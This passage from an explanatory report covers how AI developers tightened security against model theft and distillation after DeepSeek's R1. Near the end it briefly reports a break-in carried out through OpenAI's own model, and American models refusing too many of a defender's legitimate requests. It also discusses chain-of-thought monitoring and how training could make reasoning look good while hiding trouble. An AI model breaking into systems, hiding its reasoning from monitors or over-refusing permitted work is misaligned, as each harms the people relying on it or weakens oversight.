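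OpenAI has since tightened its verification rules. By late 2026, a person could verify only one account or organisation, and some products required proof that the business was real, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. Applicants who failed could not get details of the decision, and OpenAI's staff could not override it.

### Anthropic's higher security level

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. One part makes it harder for customers to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other protects the model's weights from theft.

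Anthropic adopted the stricter protections because of Claude Opus 4's own abilities, not because of DeepSeek. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and the company could no longer rule out that it needed the protections. Anthropic had begun preparing after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, when it saw that the next models might come close to the threshold. It had written about one of the main measures, two-person approval for access to weights, in July 2023.

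The security part consists of more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Staff computers run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief could copy a model of R1's size in about 11 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need nearly eight days at a megabyte per second, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic called its version of this control "preliminary" and said it would lower the limits over time.

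The standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It does not cover a state that targets Anthropic specifically, or employees who already have access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic had narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders earlier the same month. It left out the most capable states on the grounds that the model should not meaningfully add to the harm they could already do.

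That reasoning makes sense for weapons, since a government with its own weapons programme hardly needs Claude's advice, but not for competition between countries. A government could steal the weights and pass them to a company six months behind, which would catch up at once. If fear of DeepSeek had shaped the standard, targeted theft by China would have been the first threat to include.

Anthropic's account is easier to check than anything OpenAI published about its own defences. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, and the company holds several security certificates that required audits. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, just inside the 5% to 10% it had said the level would need. The certificates are evidence of orderly procedures, but they do not show whether a skilled team could steal the weights,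 and Anthropic did not publish the audits. Outsiders could test the weapons safeguards more directly, because Anthropic paid people who found ways past them. These testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it knew how to fix.

### OpenAI's internal security

On 8 July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its internal security. Unnamed people close to the company told the newspaper that it had been strengthening security since 2024 but sped up after DeepSeek released R1. One of them, who was close to the security team, said the episode had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous" (quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*).

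OpenAI now kept projects in separate compartments, which staff called "tents", so that only people admitted to a project could see or discuss it. It also required fingerprint scans for some rooms, blocked its internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval, and kept some systems physically separate from outside networks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

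Publicly, however, OpenAI denied that it was responding to a specific breach, and a spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company was "investing heavily" in security as it sought "to lead the industry", according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that warnings from US officials about industrial espionage were another influence.

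The two accounts are compatible, because distillation is not a breach and R1 may only have sped up work already under way. Several of the examples predate R1. OpenAI limited information about o1 to a "tent" of approved staff while developing it in 2024. The retired general Paul Nakasone joined its board in June of that year, and Dane Stuckey, formerly of the data company Palantir, became its head of information security in October. OpenAI also had reason to worry before R1, because a hacker had got into its internal messages in 2023. The company told its employees but not the public. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reports that some staff asked whether China could do the same.

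R1 therefore did not cause the policy, but it did speed it up if the unnamed insiders were right. That effect would be odd, because OpenAI had complained that DeepSeek copied its models' answers, which fingerprint scanners and tents do not protect. OODA Loop mentions that OpenAI also added measures against distillation but does not describe them. OpenAI may have treated DeepSeek as evidence that Chinese rivals would try to get its technology by any means, which would justify guarding everything.

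Most of these measures mainly protect trade secrets, but the public benefits from those that also protect the weights of a dangerous model. No outsider has confirmed how well any of them work, and OpenAI's own descriptions are general. In a document on its partnerships with governments, OpenAI refers to "hardware-backed security" and "strong cryptographic safeguards" without saying who has tested them. The tents also had drawbacks inside the company. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though access later became more flexible. Such restrictions could also keep safety staff from hearing about a project early enough to object.

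### Anthropic excludes Chinese-owned firms

Anthropic already barred customers in China, and on 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. The new rule covers any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country where Anthropic does not sell.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force Chinese-owned firms to share data or work with intelligence services, and that these firms could use Claude for military purposes. It adds that they could use "techniques like distillation" to improve their own models. The post does not name DeepSeek. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) mentions DeepSeek only as background to Amodei's campaign for restrictions on China.

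The ban was expensive, so it is hard to dismiss as a gesture. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions and was the first by a major American AI company to exclude customers by ownership. As a defence, it works less well against customers who hide who owns them. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described five months later used false accounts and resellers, which the earlier rules had also prohibited.

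### Detecting copiers

By 2026 the developers were putting more effort into detecting copying while it was happening. In its February post on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Anthropic announced new software to detect distillation, stricter checks on the kinds of account that copiers used most, and work on making Claude's answers less useful for training other models. It also began sharing technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

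Developers can rarely identify a copier from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations with coordinated timing.

Developers look for such patterns because even an accurate detector can flag far more honest customers than copiers. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and that a detector catches 95% of copiers but also flags 1% of honest customers. Among 100,000 accounts, it would catch 95 copiers and flag 999 honest customers. A company that blocked every flagged account would lose about ten honest customers for each copier it stopped. Helen Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that developers must balance preventing misuse against easy access to their products.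 She judged that their efforts against misuse in general had had "mixed success".

Sharing information helps because someone whom one company bans for copying its models often moves to another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to exchange information about threats to public safety, such as help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that a year later the three companies were also using the Forum to exchange information about distillation. This helps protect their products. It also helps protect the public if copied models lose their safeguards, but the companies would have had a commercial reason to cooperate either way.

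### Did the defences hold?

Developers reported that their defences against distillation did not hold. OpenAI told Congress in February 2026, ten months after the identity checks began, that it had found "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its protections, according to the Taipei Times. Anthropic found that resellers replaced each account it banned with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

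Anthropic's much larger counts for the summer of 2026 are harder to interpret, because the copying may have grown, Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, or both. Finding a campaign while it is still running, as Anthropic did with MiniMax, is better than discovering it after the rival's model comes out, but the copier keeps whatever it has already collected. Copiers can also buy saved conversations from other companies, in which case the developer sees only an ordinary customer. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this route as the harder one to close. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, calls the industry's defences "necessary, but insufficient" and argues that the government should step in.

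The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 exposed a different weakness, because the danger came from OpenAI's own model rather than from someone stealing or copying one. OpenAI responded with isolated test environments and monitoring of all agents that use its model Astra, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was still holding back many research projects until they met a tougher security standard.

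### What outsiders lost

Hiding a model's reasoning deprives safety researchers of evidence that developers themselves rely on. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists reading a model's reasoning among the company's main layers of defence. Outside researchers usually cannot read a closed model's reasoning. They can read R1's, so anyone can confirm DeepSeek's finding that much of the model's objectionable text was in its chain of thought and not in its final answers. A tester who sees only a cleaned summary could miss such a problem completely.

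OpenAI's safety argument for hiding its models' reasoning still has some merit. If companies had to show all of it, they would be tempted to train their models to write reasoning that looks good, which would make it less useful for spotting trouble. That is a reason not to publish the raw text to all users, but companies could still give it to a few vetted researchers under an agreement not to train on it.

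Account checks and detection also affect researchers. A safety test often sends thousands of similar prompts on one narrow subject, which looks much like distillation. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes because copiers had posed as both. Researchers who fail OpenAI's checks can keep the access they already have but may be unable to study its newest models, whose risks are least understood.

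Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. According to a letter published in August by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), the company that OpenAI's model broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused too many of its requests. The letter warned that companies and governments may turn to Chinese models if they come to see American ones as unreliable.
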